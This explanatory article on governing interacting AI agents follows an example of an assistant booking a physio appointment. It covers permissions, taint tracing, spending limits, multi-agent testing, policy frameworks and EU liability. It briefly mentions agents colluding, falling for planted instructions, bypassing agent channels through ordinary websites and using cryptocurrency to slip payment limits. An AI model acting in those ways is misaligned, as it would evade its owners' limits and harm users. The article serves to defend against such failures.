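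An identifier doesn't make an agent trustworthy, and a certificate may not either. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often didn't check them. One study found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it, perhaps because the sites that most needed a certificate were the most eager to get one.

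### What may it do, and on whose word?

Ruth's permission covers one booking, up to £70, until Friday. Ordinary software should enforce these limits, because someone could persuade a model to ignore them. The permission should also narrow each time one agent passes it to another. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) write that an agent that creates others should generally give them only part of its own authority. By the same rule, the scheduling service should be able to reserve a slot but not charge her card.

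Narrow permissions limit the damage from stolen tokens and planted instructions, but they can't stop the assistant from choosing the worst of the clinics that charge £69. Today's tokens also usually work with one service each, as Chan and colleagues note, so they can't link an agent's actions at the clinic with those at the scheduling company.

If the booking goes wrong, each company will have its own logs and no automatic way to combine them. Reid and colleagues suggest *taint tracing*, an established technique in which software labels each piece of data or instruction with its origin and keeps the label through every later step. A "cartilage tear" in Ruth's care record would then still be labelled "health app, from step counts". Her insurer could also refuse an instruction to change her bank details if the label showed that it originated on a website.

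A label that records where a claim started does not guarantee that the claim is true. If a model reads ten sources and writes one sentence, software designed to be cautious has to attach all ten labels to that sentence. Labels accumulate this way until nearly everything looks suspect. Every company also has to keep the labels, because if one agent drops them, later agents can't trace the claim to its source.

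### How much can it spend before someone stops it?

Simple limits would have stopped both the booksellers' loop and the nine-day exchange between Ash and Flux. But a limit has to cover the whole job. If Ruth's assistant starts ten helpers and each inherits her £70 limit, together they can spend £700. Even then, if 10,000 assistants fall for the same fake clinic, their users can lose £700,000 without any assistant exceeding its limit.

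Reid and colleagues describe a team of agents that share a daily allowance of paid requests to an outside service. Each agent gains by using as many as it likes, so the allowance runs out early, even for agents that have made few requests. An equal ration for each agent would prevent this but waste requests whenever some agents had little to do.

Limits can also apply to all agents at once. Chan and colleagues propose separate *agent channels*, so that a clinic could suspend agents' access during an outbreak of self-copying instructions while people kept using its website. The channels help only if agents use them, and an agent that can operate the ordinary website may use that instead. Agents may also get around strict payment limits. Hadfield and colleagues expect that some would turn to cryptocurrencies, where payments are hard to reverse.

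Ruth can cancel her appointment, but the cancellation has to reach the scheduling service too, or the slot will stay reserved. Once an agent has made a binding commitment to another company, its owner can't undo it alone. As Reid and colleagues point out, the owner then depends on cooperation, contracts or courts, all much slower than agents. A cancellation period agreed in advance would help. For example, the clinic could hold the slot for two hours and take payment only if Ruth hadn't objected by then.

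Banks already reverse fraudulent payments, and researchers have built software that returns an agent's work to an earlier saved state. But nobody can undo an injury or make the clinic forget Ruth's symptom diary. Easy reversal might also make users and developers careless, since someone else would bear the losses from their mistakes. Chan and colleagues suggest users could pay an insurance premium or part of each loss.

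### Why isn't it enough to test each application?

Suppose the clinic's agent replies "confirmed", meaning it has received the request, and Ruth's assistant takes this to mean she has an appointment. Each application could still pass all its maker's tests. Reid and colleagues warn that even a field in a fixed format, such as "deadline" or "authorised", can mean different things to two companies.

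One recommendation is to use shared test environments and joint exercises in which testers deliberately compromise one agent, because tests of single agents can't reliably show how far an attack will spread. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI and Governance* likewise calls for tests of several interacting agents, not just of individual replies.

A useful test would have to vary at least four things:

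- **Models.** Agents that share a model may all accept the same false claim, so testers should compare identical agents with mixed ones.
- **Owners.** Agents from different companies should have separate data and logs, as they would in real use.
- **Incentives.** An honest booking agent may behave differently once its owner tells it to fill the diary.
- **Numbers.** Some failures, such as the surge from cars that all charge in the same hour, appear only with thousands of agents.

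With five possible models for each of the four applications in an errand, there are 625 line-ups. Three sets of incentives and four group sizes bring the total to 7,500, not counting changes to the instructions. Testers can try only a sample, so a pass is weak evidence about the line-ups they left out. They also have few real cases to copy. Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026, including online marketplaces, insurers and financial firms, and found that these companies rarely connected agents by design. When they did, one agent usually handed a job to another with the full context, which leaves little room for misunderstanding.

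### What have official bodies done?

The Cooperative AI Foundation and the Brookings Institution held a workshop with 40 experts in Paris in 2026 and wrote a memo based on it. The foundation's summary of 2 September, *New Memo*, gives five areas for action. *Identify* covers standard agent IDs and registries of models. *Evaluate* covers testing how agents behave with other systems, including whether they collude. *Monitor* calls for automatic containment that works as fast as the agents do. *Report* covers spotting and reporting incidents before they grow into wider failures. *Incentivise* covers liability, insurance and the standards that buyers set.

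These are sensible aims, but the announcement of a follow-up seminar, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *When AI Agents Meet*, lists who should carry them out among the questions for discussion.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which supports open protocols and research on agents' security and identity. NIST asked for comments on agent security by 9 March 2026 and on a paper about agent identity and authorisation by 2 April, and planned meetings with industry from April. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the identity work may lead to a demonstration that applies existing login and permission standards to agents. NIST's frameworks aren't binding, but they often influence regulators and buyers.

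On 22 January 2026, Singapore launched a framework for companies that use AI agents. It updated the framework on 20 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Updated Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) lists its four parts: assess and limit the risks in advance, make people meaningfully accountable, put technical controls in place, and enable users to act responsibly. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that the framework is voluntary, but companies remain legally accountable for their agents, including those they buy from others.

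A clinic that followed this advice would still have no control over the scheduling company's logs. Reid and colleagues therefore distinguish agents that one organisation governs, agents whose owners have agreed on common rules, and agents that interact under no common authority. Ruth's insurer could create common rules by requiring every clinic on its list to use the same definitions, keep compatible records and allow cancellations. A clinic that her assistant finds on the open web would not have agreed to those rules.

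### Who pays when the advice was false?

Suppose Ruth lives in Dublin, and her clinic offers patients a knee adviser under the clinic's name, although another company built it. The adviser wrongly tells her assistant that her knee can take heavy squats. The assistant books her into a weights class, and she tears a ligament.

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) may help Ruth. It applies to products that go on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. She wouldn't have to show that anyone was careless, but she would have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect injured her.

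Under the Directive, software counts as a product whether it runs on a phone or in the cloud, but information, such as the contents of an e-book, does not. The adviser's maker might argue that "heavy squats are safe" is just information. Ruth's better argument is that the software was defective because it produced dangerous advice about her own knee. The Directive has no rule on how to treat a chatbot's answer, so courts will probably have to decide.

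One claim she could make against the assistant's maker is that the assistant itself was defective. A court must consider the foreseeable effects of other products that people can be expected to use with the assistant, including connected ones. False advice is foreseeable, so an assistant that acts on a risky medical claim without checking it may not be safe enough. The maker can't escape liability by showing that it designed the assistant to learn and that the assistant then behaved unexpectedly.

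Alternatively, Ruth could argue that the adviser was a component of the assistant. This argument works only if the assistant's maker authorised or consented to the connection, for example by presenting the adviser as part of its own product. Making a connection technically possible, or failing to forbid it, isn't enough. The maker could therefore be liable for an adviser it built in but not for one that the assistant found through A2A, even if Ruth saw the same message in both cases.

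| Party | Position under the Directive |
|---|---|
| Adviser's developer | Liable if a defect in the adviser caused the injury |
| Assistant's developer | Liable if the assistant was defective, or if the defective adviser was a component within its control |
| Clinic | May count as a manufacturer because it put its name on the adviser |
| Directory that sold the adviser | Liable only if it looked like the supplier and can't name a responsible company in the EU within a month of Ruth's request |
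| Ruth | May get less if she was partly at fault, for example by not installing a safety update |

If several companies are liable, Ruth can claim the full amount from any of them, and that company can then pursue the others. No contract term can take this right away from her. She can also ask the court to order the companies to disclose evidence, and if one refuses, the court must presume that its product was defective. The same presumption applies if a product lacks logs that the law requires. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she may need to show only that a defect, or its link to her injury, was likely.

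The Directive covers injury, damage to property that isn't purely for business, and the loss of personal data files. It doesn't cover financial loss or a privacy breach alone. If an adviser said that Ruth's policy paid for six sessions when it paid for only two, she might owe €280 for the other four and have no claim under the Directive. Most of the harm her errand could do, such as a bad price, a lost slot or a leaked diary, would therefore fall under other laws, including contract and data protection law. The Directive also exempts free open-source software supplied outside any business, which may leave some users of self-hosted assistants with nobody to claim from.

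Some lawmakers want to make the agent a legal party. Hadfield and colleagues report that Argentina's congress is considering a form of company that people would own and agents would run, and that Delaware has introduced a similar proposal. Such a company could sign contracts and be sued, but its owners could also use it to avoid liability. If it had no money, winning a case against it wouldn't pay for Ruth's treatment.

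### Surveillance, small firms and constant approval

An identity system that can trace a harmful agent can also trace a whistleblower's agent. Chan and colleagues warn that leaked activity logs could show attackers which agents to target and which services those agents use. The registry Hadfield and colleagues describe reduces this danger by hiding the owner's name. A neutral third party could also keep sensitive details and release them only through a legal process. Ruth could then question thirty clinics and give her name to only one. But somebody would still hold the records that connect her to her agent, and a government could change the rules for access to them after everyone had registered.

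Large companies can bear the cost of compliance more easily. If certification costs £50,000, a company whose assistant has ten million users pays half a penny per user, while one with 5,000 users pays £10. The EU Directive makes one concession to small firms by letting a manufacturer that uses their software agree not to reclaim compensation from them, though injured people can still sue them directly. Matching the strictness of checks to the risk would also help, since a company whose agent only answers questions about opening hours shouldn't need the same certificate as one whose agent moves money.

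Human approval seems the simplest safeguard, but checking every message quickly uses up the time an agent saves. If Ruth's assistant exchanges three messages with each of thirty clinics and she spends 20 seconds on each message, she will need half an hour, long enough to ring three clinics. A record of her approval could also make it easier to blame her afterwards. Reid and colleagues recommend asking for approval only before transactions that are large or irreversible. Ruth could set her limits once, let the assistant reserve any slot she can cancel for free, and approve the £70 payment herself.
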